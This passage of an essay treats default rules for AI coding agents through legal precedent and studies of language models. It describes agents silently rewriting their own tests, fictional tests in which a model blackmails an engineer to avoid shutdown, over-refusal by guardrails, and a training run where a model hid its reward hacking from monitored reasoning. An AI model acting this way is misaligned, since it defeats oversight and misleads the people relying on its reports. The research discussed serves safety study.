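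IBP abstained in 0.5% of cases, compared with 26.9% for the system that treated each case as a whole. At those rates, a company with 1,000 unusual jobs would send about 5 of them to a human if it used IBP and about 269 if it used the other system. Reviewers who receive hundreds of referrals may rush them and add new mistakes to the log. But a low abstention rate is useful only if the extra predictions are right, since a program could avoid abstaining by guessing at random.

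When a new act repeats A and G, abstaining is the best choice if someone can review the two old cases. The other methods give a verdict on the new act without examining why the old verdicts conflict. A reviewer who sees both cases together can ask her colleagues what happened, then correct the slip, add the missing column or overrule one of the verdicts. If the agent has to act before anyone answers, it still needs a default.

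## Whether to forbid or allow what no past case settles

On the cautious reading of the coding agent's log, the three decided cases settle 11 of the 32 combinations of factors. The default, which is the outcome the company fixes in advance for gaps and unresolved ties, settles the other 21.

Neither forbidding nor allowing everything the cases leave open suits this log. The first default would forbid an agent from making an ordinary change within its task and reporting it, because no reviewer has ruled on such routine work. If the company instead allows whatever is left open, an agent may rewrite its own test and edit unrelated files without permission, in ways that are hard to undo, as long as it says so afterwards.

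More cases would leave fewer acts unsettled, but the company still couldn't infer from them whether to allow or forbid the rest. The log is consistent with both "everything else is allowed" and "everything else is forbidden", and each new verdict applies only to similar acts. The proportion of violations in the log doesn't help either, since it depends on which jobs the company examined. The company has to choose a default on other grounds, such as whether wrongly allowing acts would do more harm than wrongly forbidding them.

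### The criminal law's default of permission

Criminal law generally allows whatever no law forbids. Lawyers call this the principle of legality, or *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"). Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits convicting people of acts that were not crimes at the time, and governments may not suspend it even in wartime. A related principle, fair notice, requires that people can find out beforehand which acts could lead to punishment.

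Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Santos* (2008), the operator of an illegal lottery had paid the winners and the runners who worked for him. Prosecutors called these payments money laundering because he had used the "proceeds" of a crime to promote it. He received 60 months in prison for the gambling and 210 for the money laundering. But Congress had not said whether "proceeds" meant all receipts or only profits. Dictionaries supported both meanings, and both fit the rest of the statute. Justice Scalia wrote in the lead opinion that the tie must go to the defendant, so "proceeds" meant profits. Congress extended the definition to receipts the following year.

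Lenity rarely decides a case on its own. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that it requires "grievous" ambiguity, and Ha, in the *Wake Forest Law Review Online*, explains that courts turn to it only at the end of interpretation. *Money Laundering* (2008), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Santos*, reports that judges have come to disfavour the doctrine. A reviewer who followed the judges' practice would not clear Case F, the silent but authorised rewriting of a test, just because the log supports two readings. She would first ask why agents have to report changes, and the answer might settle the case.

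### Courts that filled the gap themselves

English judges once claimed the power to punish harmful conduct that no existing offence covered. In *Shaw v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the defendant had published a directory of London prostitutes after Parliament banned them from soliciting in the street. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for conspiracy to corrupt public morals. Viscount Simonds said the courts kept a "residual power" over offences against the public welfare because legislators cannot foresee every kind of wickedness. Lord Reid dissented, saying courts could not create new offences.

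Simonds had a reasonable argument for prohibiting by default, since someone who invents a new way to do harm should not necessarily benefit from its novelty. But "public morals" set no clear limit on the power he claimed. A commentator quoted in *The right to protection from retroactive criminal law* called the decision "a serious blow" to the principle of legality.

The House of Lords retreated in *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd* (1972), which concerned a magazine that printed advertisements from men seeking sex with other men. The judges said that only Parliament could create new crimes, but they did not overrule *Shaw*. Lord Reid still thought *Shaw* was wrong, but he accepted it for the sake of certainty and said it applied to "cases reasonably analogous". The courts could therefore no longer invent offences, but they could still extend one they had already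 invented. Two years later, in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Withers*, the House held that conspiracy to commit a "public mischief" was not a crime, because it was too vague to be fair to defendants.

In *Knuller*, Lord Reid also distinguished between exempting conduct from punishment and making it "lawful in the full sense". A company should similarly mark in its log which actions were allowed only by default, so that nobody mistakes them for precedents. Suppose Case E, in which the agent openly rewrites its test and the change is easy to undo, goes ahead only because the default is to allow it. If someone then enters E as "allowed", the log will settle 13 combinations instead of 11, although no reviewer has judged anything new.

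Courts can still develop existing offences gradually. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), one defendant had posted racist material to individuals, and another had sent a friend salt as a joke, causing a terrorism scare when the envelope leaked. Prosecutors charged both with public nuisance, which required harm to the public as a whole. The House of Lords refused to treat separate harms to individuals as a common injury. Lord Bingham said that judges must enlarge an offence step by step and "not with one large leap". Parliament has since replaced this offence with a statutory one, as the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026) explains.

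### Whether the defendant could have foreseen the extension

The US Supreme Court case *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) involved such a leap. In 1960, two Black college students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore. The store served Black customers in every other department and had posted no notice excluding them from this one. An employee put up a "no trespassing" sign only after they sat down. The students refused to leave, and a court convicted them under a statute against *entering* land after a notice forbidding entry. The state's highest court upheld the convictions by reading the statute to include *remaining* after being told to leave.

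The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students had no fair warning of this reading. It considered a narrow, precise statute more misleading in this situation than a vague one, because the precise statute gives people a false sense of security, while a vague one at least alerts them that it might cover their conduct. The Court repeated in *Marks v. United States* (1977) that when judges unforeseeably expand the definition of a crime, it has the same effect as a retroactive criminal law.

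Earlier decisions can provide the warning that a vague law lacks. In 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld a conviction under a vaguely worded Tennessee sex-offence statute, partly because the state's courts had already refused to read it narrowly. English courts faced a harder question when they abolished a husband's immunity from prosecution for raping his wife.

That immunity came from a 1736 book by the judge Sir Matthew Hale, who wrote that a wife gave irrevocable consent when she married. From 1949, courts made exceptions, such as when a court had ordered a separation, granted a provisional divorce or forbidden the husband to molest his wife. In *R v R* (1991), the Court of Appeal and then the House of Lords abandoned the immunity altogether. The Court of Appeal described this as removing an offensive legal fiction rather than creating a new offence.

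The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) concerned another man, who had raped his wife in September 1990, before the appeal decisions in *R v R*. He argued that his conviction was retrospective punishment. The court unanimously disagreed. It held that judges may clarify an offence from case to case if the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and reasonably foreseeable. English courts had been narrowing a husband's immunity for decades, so its abolition had become foreseeable.

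He had some evidence on his side. The day before the attack, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had completed a working paper that treated the immunity as generally accepted law, subject to exceptions. But the Commission could find hardly anyone who still defended the reasoning behind the immunity, and it provisionally proposed abolishing the immunity. Two months later, one judge upheld the immunity because he thought an Act of Parliament had preserved it. Six of the 17 members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which considered the case first, thought the conviction violated the Convention. A series of exceptions can suggest either that a rule is about to disappear or that it still applies everywhere else. The court relied on the obvious wrongfulness of rape as well as the trend in the case law.

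The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). A stabbing victim had died about 15 months after the attack, and an old common-law rule barred a murder conviction if the victim survived more than a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule and upheld the conviction. The US Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, because the change was not "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law.

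In *Bouie*, *S.W.* and *Rogers*, the courts asked whether the defendant could have foreseen the extension from existing law. This is a weaker requirement than precedential constraint. The cases before *R v R* did not force the courts to abolish the immunity, but they made abolition likely enough that a lawyer could have warned of it.

In our log, a violation in F would be fairly easy to foresee. In both recorded violations the agent did not report what it had done, and having permission did not excuse the agent in Case C. A violation in E would be harder to foresee, because no reviewer has condemned an agent that reported what it did. If the reviewer in Case A had written that rewriting the test was enough for a violation, the operator in E would have had clear warning.

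### What learners assume from prohibitions

People learning rules also have to decide how to treat acts that no rule mentions. Psychologists call a default assumption about such acts a closure principle. One such principle, *natural liberty*, allows everything not forbidden, while another, *residual prohibition*, forbids everything not allowed.

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people either prohibitions or permissions and asked about an act the rules did not cover. In their first two experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to assume natural liberty, the principle that an act is allowed unless a rule forbids it. The answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance.

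A later experiment with 93 people found a clearer difference between the groups and included a third group that learned rules of both kinds. This group's answers differed much more from those of the permission group (t = 6.98, where t is the difference divided by its standard error) than from those of the prohibition group (t = 2.05). Gaus and Nichols conclude that people who learn both kinds of rule tend somewhat toward natural liberty.

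In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the main comparison with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where the mice had a rule book containing only two rules. Half read rules allowing mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read rules forbidding it. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 whether a mouse could visit the green barn.

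| Rules learned | Visit is permissible | Visit is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 |

Another 40 adults learned that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. On average, they rated the permissibility of the visit at 4.02, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. Instructions about what an agent must do may therefore give people little idea of what else it is allowed to do.

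*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) studied 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six. Unlike the adults, children who had learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new acts until about age five.

The adults' answers make sense if they trusted the teacher to be informative. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned that if the green barn were banned, there would have been a separate rule against it. Stegall and colleagues also told participants that the book had only two rules, which gave them good reason to treat the list as complete.

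An incident log is a different kind of list, because nobody chooses its entries to teach the whole policy. Suppose that a certain kind of act has a prior probability *p* of being forbidden, and that the log would by now contain a violation of that kind with probability *q* if it were. If the log contains none, the probability that it is forbidden falls to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With *p* at 50% and *q* at 95%, the probability that the act is forbidden falls to about 5%, so the absence of a violation is strong evidence that the act is allowed. If *q* is only 20%, perhaps because the act is rare or hard to detect, the probability falls only to 44%, and the reader has learned almost nothing. Someone who treats a log of violations as the mice's complete rule book will therefore allow too much.

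### The cost of each mistake

The choice between allowing and blocking an unsettled act depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* now be the probability that the company would forbid the act if it considered the matter, *H* the harm from wrongly allowing it, and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Allowing has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking has an expected cost of *(1 − p)B*. Allowing is cheaper when

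p < B / (B + H).

Suppose that blocking a legitimate job costs $100 of someone's time. If the agent's change is easy to undo and a mistake would also cost $100, the company should allow the change whenever *p*, the probability that it is prohibited, is below 50%. If the agent might delete the only copy of a database worth $100,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the company should block the deletion even if it is 99% sure that the deletion is acceptable.

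But a thousand needless blocks at $100 each cost as much as losing the database. They are also easier to overlook, because a lost database causes an obvious incident, while a user whose job the agent refused may just do the work herself. Companies may therefore underestimate *B*, and a strict default would worsen the over-refusal that some guardrails already cause.

Blocking also prevents the company from learning whether an unfamiliar act would have been useful. Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies because people can explore new circumstances without getting permission first. This is a good argument for letting a coding agent try an unfamiliar change on a disposable copy of a program, but it is much weaker when the experiment could destroy someone else's property.

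### Referring the act to a person

An agent can also ask someone with authority. If asking costs $10 in time and delay and the reviewer always answers correctly, it is the cheapest choice for the easily reversed change whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%. If *p* is 1% for the database deletion, the expected cost is $1,000 for allowing it, $99 for blocking it, and $10 for asking.

The comparison changes if reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly approves one forbidden deletion in ten, asking costs $110 ($10 plus $100 in expected harm), and blocking becomes slightly cheaper. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything is therefore poor protection against the most harmful acts, where companies are most likely to rely on human approval.

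Judges don't have this option in the same form. In *R v R*, the Court of Appeal considered whether to leave the immunity to Parliament, but it still had to decide the appeal. An agent can stop before acting or change what it is about to do. If the agent in F reports its authorised rewriting, the facts become those of Case B, which a reviewer has already allowed, so no one needs to decide whether permission to rewrite excuses not reporting it.

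We can use this to build a better default for the 21 unsettled combinations. Being able to undo a change easily helps only if the user knows about the change, so the default should treat unreported changes separately.

| Unsettled act | Combinations | Default |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, or reported and easy to undo | 7 | allow |
| Not reported | 9 | require a report, then allow |
| Reported, hard to undo, and with some other fault | 5 | ask a person |

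Once the agent reports the change, either Case B or the first row allows each of the nine previously unreported acts. Only five combinations then need a person's attention. The user has already given permission in two of them, so the company might decide to allow those too. E falls in the first row. This default depends on the agent judging accurately what is easy to undo, since an agent that wrongly considers a deletion reversible will never ask about it.

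While it waits for an answer, the agent can continue with other parts of the job. If nobody replies, it should not make the hard-to-undo change, and it should report that it hasn't. If a reviewer answers, her verdict should go in the log, but an outcome reached by default should not. To settle E, for example, a company could ask a reviewer to judge it. Allowing E would settle two more combinations, including E, and finding a violation because of the rewriting would settle four.

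### Which reasons for lenity apply to software

Ha lists three modern justifications for lenity: fair notice to the defendant, the separation of powers and a presumption in favour of liberty. The doctrine arose in seventeenth-century England, when judges wanted to limit the growing use of the death penalty. A guardrail that stops a file edit punishes nobody, so the main historical reason for lenity does not apply to it.

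Fair notice matters less for the same reason. A user who learns of a restriction when the guardrail applies it can still finish the job another way, whereas a defendant who learns of a new crime at trial can no longer avoid committing it. But notice matters just as much if a person will suffer for what the agent did. If the company decides that E should be a violation, it can reasonably block such changes from then on, but it should not discipline an employee whose agent had already made one when nothing in the log gave warning.

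The separation-of-powers argument for lenity applies better to guardrails. Lenity leaves it to the legislature to create crimes, as *Santos* left it to Congress to define "proceeds". A guardrail that invents prohibitions likewise makes a decision that belongs to the company or the user. But a guardrail that permits every unsettled act may also make someone else's decision, particularly if the result is permanent. The argument therefore supports asking the person with authority more than it supports allowing unsettled acts by default.

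The presumption of liberty protects people, who don't need the state's approval for everything they do, but a coding agent has only the authority others have given it. If a user asks it to delete her own draft, her freedom to decide what happens to her work is a good reason to comply. If the agent decides on its own to delete a test that is in its way, that reason is missing, and the user's interest in controlling her project counts against the deletion.

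## Giving past cases to a language model in its prompt or its training

A company can convey its verdicts on past cases to an agent by including the cases in the model's prompt for each decision or by training the model on them in advance. A case in a prompt is easy to correct, because a reviewer can edit or delete it before the next decision. It is much harder to remove the influence of a mistaken case once the model has trained on it.

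### Deciding from retrieved cases

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, developed a way to decide new cases from past decisions instead of written rules. It has three steps:

1. A program retrieves the past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent, if it is similar enough to support the same decision, or as inapplicable, if it differs in some critical way.
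3. The program combines the verdicts of the chosen precedents into a decision.

The second step is a simple form of distinguishing, since it requires no explanation of why a case doesn't apply. The language model gets a separate prompt for each retrieved case, so it doesn't weigh one precedent against another. For Case F, in which the agent silently rewrote its test with permission, the model would consider Cases A, B and C in turn. If it accepted all three as precedents, F would be a violation by two votes to one, but if it accepted only Case B, F would be allowed.

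Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks, with 95 people and with off-the-shelf language models. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. The other was to match the toxicity ratings, from 1 to 5, that members of two groups had given social media posts. Both groups had seen toxic content online, but only one had been a target of it. For comparison, people and models made decisions using the existing written rules or guidelines. The table shows how many percentage points more often decisions matched the real ones when they were based on 15 retrieved cases instead of the rules or guidelines.

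| Community or group | Gain over rules, people | Gain over rules, models |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games (Reddit) | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Toxicity, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Only the gains for AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly, could easily be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are lenient even in ambiguous cases, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

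After reviewing the cases, the participants also made their own decisions, without having to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than rule-based ones. People could apparently recognise which cases were relevant, but lost the benefit when they were free to overrule them. Some of that benefit may have come from combining several past verdicts, which averages out individual errors. In AmItheAsshole, again the exception, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones.

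Accuracy also depended on the number of retrieved cases. It levelled off at three cases for one toxicity group and at five for Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten for Games. When very few cases were retrieved, sometimes none had the right verdict, so choosing among them could not produce it.

These results don't show that cases are better than rules in general. The written rules were ones the communities and the designers of the rating task had already produced. With LiSA, broad rules drawn from user reports did better than stored cases when the reports were correct. The answer counted as right was also whatever the community or group had decided, so a method that reproduced its biases would score well.

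### Changing the verdicts on the same facts

In case law grounding, the model chooses the precedents and a program then combines their verdicts. A simpler design puts similar past decisions in the prompt beside the written policy and lets the model decide the new case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given such prompts respond to the recorded verdicts or to the facts.

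Researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty, as five or six numbered criteria each. From 310 invented requests, they chose 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then wrote six near-copies of each request, changing a few details so that the policy called for approving three and denying the other three. They gave the model one of these sets of three, with all three marked "approve", all three marked "deny", or no verdicts.

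One guest requested a refund because the hot water in an Airbnb apartment ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covered advertised amenities that didn't work but excluded minor inconveniences. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. The researchers then gave it three weaker claims as past cases, including one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek never approved the refund when these claims were marked "deny" and always approved it when they were marked "approve".

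The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across all 65 requests. Without any past cases, it was 51.5%.

| Verdict on the past cases | Their facts called for approval | Their facts called for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the verdicts from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1.

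The result model would justify some of this. If the company approved a weaker claim, it should also approve a stronger one, and "approve" verdicts on weaker claims raised approval from 58.5% to 76.7%. If it denied a stronger claim, it should also deny a weaker one, and "deny" verdicts on stronger claims lowered approval from 34.6% to 6.4%. "Approve" verdicts on stronger claims don't bind the decision on a weaker one, and they had little effect. But "deny" verdicts on weaker claims lowered approval by 26 points, although under the result model, denying a weaker claim is no reason to deny a stronger one. DeepSeek may simply have been copying the verdicts.

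Even correct precedents made DeepSeek stricter. Its approval rate was below 51.5% whether the past cases had been correctly approved or correctly denied. A company could therefore check every verdict in its records and still make the model approve fewer borderline requests by showing it three correctly approved cases.

Telling the model to ignore past verdicts only partly reduced their effect. Yao and colleagues added a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome, which reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. A direct instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it to 29.1. In a separate experiment with invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

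### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with small, medium and large models from Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT). They also used a second set of near-copies, which changed only the details relevant to the criterion that made each request a close call. The next table shows two effects in percentage points. The verdict effect is the change in approval when the verdicts switch from "deny" to "approve". The facts effect is the change in approval when unlabelled cases that deserve approval replace unlabelled cases that deserve denial.

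| Model | Verdict effect, first set | Verdict effect, second set | Facts effect, first set | Facts effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
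| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

Four of the seven models followed the recorded verdicts. The researchers detected no average shift toward the verdicts in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and Sol moved slightly away from them with the second set of near-copies. Verdicts can affect a model's decisions on individual requests even when the average effect is near zero. With the second set, "approve" verdicts raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

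These models had a written policy and were told to apply it, so ignoring a mistaken verdict was arguably the right response. The experiment therefore only partly tests whether models can infer unstated rules. In our coding log, the verdicts are the only evidence of what the company forbids. Opus and Sol might follow verdicts much more closely if they had no written policy.

### Cases shown without a verdict

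Yao and colleagues found that past cases still influence a model when it sees only the facts, so a designer who distrusts the old verdicts can't make the cases neutral just by deleting them. In all six Claude and GPT models tested, unlabelled cases that deserved approval led to fewer approvals than unlabelled cases that deserved denial. This held for both sets of near-copies.

For example, DeepSeek denied the hot-water request in all six attempts after seeing the stronger claims without verdicts, and once called the problem a minor inconvenience. Those claims included an apartment with no running water and one with no hot water for a whole winter stay. After seeing the weaker claims without verdicts, DeepSeek approved the request every time.

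One explanation is that the model treats the stronger claims as typical of what the policy covers and infers that whatever the new request lacks by comparison matters. The other is bias, where a request looks weaker beside very strong ones and stronger beside very weak ones, even though the policy has not changed. Someone judging our coding agent in the same way might find Case E, an open and easily reversed rewrite of a test, harmless after reading about deleted databases but worrying after reading about agents that asked permission for everything.

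To compare the explanations, Yao and colleagues used verdicts from three people who had judged some of the requests from the written policy alone. The facts effect in DeepSeek was −24.6 points for requests that people would approve and −25.0 for those they would deny. These results don't settle which explanation is right, because either could produce similar effects in both groups. Under either explanation, a company's choice of cases can change a decision even if no verdict appears in the prompt.

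The verdict effect also depends more than the facts effect on how similar the cases are to the request being judged. When the researchers showed DeepSeek near-copies of a *different* request under the same policy, the verdict effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, a remainder that could be due to chance. The facts effect shrank less, from −30.3 to −16.7. Removing near-duplicates may therefore protect a model from mistaken verdicts, but the cases it sees could still affect its judgments.

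### Letting a search choose the cases

In ordinary use, a search program chooses the past cases. Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to retrieve three for each request. Reversing every stored verdict moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points towards the reversed verdicts. When the store contained no near-copies of the request, reversing the verdicts still moved the rate by 15.6 points. The researchers detected no such movement in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

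But retrieval didn't necessarily improve the decisions of these stronger models. Showing them retrieved cases with *correct* verdicts reduced their agreement with the human answers by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol, compared with showing them no past cases. Sol had agreed with people 94.9% of the time without past cases, so it had little room to improve. The human answers are an imperfect standard, since the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests that people judged.

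This is consistent with the gains from precedents in Chen and Zhang's experiment, where the cases were evidence of what a particular community wanted and the alternative was a set of rules that captured it badly. In the later experiment, the policy itself set the standard, and the precedents were invented variations on the request. A company is more likely to benefit from retrieved cases if they contain information about its standards that the written policy lacks.

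If the company wants past verdicts to be binding, it should apply them in a program outside the model, as case law grounding does. This also fits the test of significant distinctions, in which a conventional program computed every answer correctly once it had the factors. If the company only wants to offer past cases as guidance, it should test the model with the verdicts shown, reversed and removed, and with no cases. It should repeat these tests with each new model, because even models from the same company respond differently.

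### Training on cases and on reasons

After training, a model can't look up the cases it learned from, so it matters how far their influence extends to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional tests that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong. In one test, a model learns it will be shut down and can blackmail an engineer. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

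The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced similar temptations and avoided the wrongful act. This reduced misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. In these answers, the assistant still avoided the wrongful act but more often explained why. With the best version of the instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%. A larger set of such transcripts, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

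Another dataset produced the same improvement with only 3 million tokens, although its situations were much less like the tests. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misconduct was still 19%.

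Training on temptations similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure, ahead even of a model trained on 85 million tokens of temptations. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never committed blackmail in the tests but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations less like the tests.

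This resembles the difficulty of inferring a rule from Case A. Transcripts in which the assistant refuses to blackmail anyone fit both "do not do serious wrong to protect your own goals" and "do not blackmail people in stories about being shut down". A model that learned the narrower rule would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Giving reasons helps rule out the narrower rule, just as a reviewer's note beside Case A would show whether the agent's silence mattered. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can also make it less useful for detecting the broader problem.

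The advice experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the situations, format and quality of the answers also changed. The earlier comparison isolates it better, since the situations were similar and the assistant avoided the wrongful act in both datasets. Even there, the researchers describe the explanations in the assistant's answers and do not know exactly why the training worked.

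They also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. In one set of experiments, a large mixture of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

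None of this is direct evidence that a model can infer an unwritten prohibition from past violations. The transcripts showed good conduct rather than condemned acts, and Anthropic had already written down the principles behind the advice. The experiments do support recording a reason with each verdict before training on the log. They also suggest varying the cases so that the model can't pass just by recognising a familiar kind of story.

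### A penalty that fitted two prohibitions

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a model probably learned a different lesson from the one its developers intended. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in this run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, meaning the notes the model produces while working out an answer.

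According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

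If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. In that case, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who watched only for suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working much better than it was.

The same penalties fit two prohibitions, "do not take shortcuts" and "do not write about taking shortcuts". A model that takes a shortcut and describes it breaks both, so penalising that behaviour doesn't show which rule the developer intended. The model can avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by leaving out the description. The second option is easier and still earns the reward for the shortcut, which may be why the model shifted towards it.

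Case A in our log could similarly support a rule against the rewriting or a rule against staying silent about it, and case E could help separate the two. In Google's run, separating the possible rules required one case in which the model took a shortcut silently and another in which it discussed a shortcut but rejected it and solved the problem honestly. Penalising the first and rewarding the second would favour a rule against taking shortcuts. But developers can penalise a silent shortcut only if they can detect it from the solution itself.

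This gets worse if graders notice shortcuts mainly because models mention them, since the penalised examples will then mostly be cases of disclosure. A company that reprimands its coding agent whenever it reports rewriting a test, and seldom discovers unreported rewrites, will discourage reporting. Its log may then show fewer violations each month even if agents rewrite just as many tests.

This was a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. However, in a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer depend on the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on written reasoning caused the fall in disclosure. Dragan and Popa present the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

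### Whether training data works like precedent

Caputo argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, has the same structure as adjudication. Judges find patterns in precedents and extend them to new disputes, much as models find patterns in training data and extend them to new prompts. In both fields, several extensions may fit the past equally well, and it is hard to control a powerful decision-maker in situations that nobody foresaw.

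Caputo compares Constitutional AI, an alignment method that trains models on written principles, with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret past law in light of the principles that best justify it. He compares alignment based on collections of cases with Cass Sunstein's legal theory, which emphasises reasoning by analogy and the fact that people can agree about particular cases without agreeing on a theory. Caputo wants developers to combine rules and cases, as courts do.

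The Anthropic experiments support combining them, since models learned more from examples when they came with reasons or followed written principles. The Google incident supports his point that past examples can be extended in more than one way, and it also shows why choosing between the extensions can't be left to training. A judge who finds two rules that fit the precedents is supposed to choose the more justifiable one and explain her choice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning moves towards whichever behaviour earns more reward.

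Training data lacks the authority of precedent, which can bind even a judge who disagrees with it. Most of the text a model first trains on is ordinary writing rather than decisions about what is allowed, and a pattern in it may be common without being right. A lawyer can also ask a judge to distinguish or overrule a particular precedent, but people usually can't identify the training examples behind a model's answer, so they can't argue that those examples don't apply.

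Cases in a prompt resemble legal precedents more closely than cases used in training do, because a user can see which ones the model received. But the resemblance is partly one of format. A common-law judge would often follow a binding precedent on the meaning of a written policy even if she would have read the policy differently. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no general tendency to do this, while DeepSeek often followed past verdicts even after being told not to rely on them. A developer who wants judge-like behaviour therefore has to specify what authority the cases have, rather than just call them precedents, and test whether the model follows them accordingly.

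### Using court judgments as training labels

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose a more definite role for adjudication. They would constrain AI systems to respect negative rights, which protect people from interference such as being killed or having their property damaged. This constraint would be separate from the goals the systems pursue. They start with rights that already have wide international support.

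A list of rights is too abstract to decide individual cases, so the proposal adds a system of adjudication. An AI system's behaviour complies with the rights if and only if the adjudicators would judge that it does. A model learns from their judgments to classify proposed behaviour as compliant or not. The AI system would use these predictions to discard unlawful plans before acting, and only a small minority of cases would go to the adjudicators.

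This has advantages over training on an incident log. Adjudicators can clear behaviour as well as condemn it, which supplies the allowed cases that most records of wrongdoing lack. Developers could also submit hypothetical cases chosen to distinguish between rules that all fit the judgments so far.

The labels would still need reasons, because a bare "violation" doesn't show which part of the behaviour was wrong. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on many similar verdicts might mainly improve performance on similar disputes. Human rights judgments usually contain detailed reasoning, so reducing them to yes-or-no labels would be wasteful.

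Another problem with defining compliance by what adjudicators would decide is that the definition can include their biases. Bajgar and Horenovsky relate their position to legal realism, which focuses on how courts actually decide rather than on what the law means in theory. A good predictor of court decisions would also learn the courts' biases, such as harsher sentences for men. These biases would not count as errors unless the adjudicators had a way to correct their own judgments.

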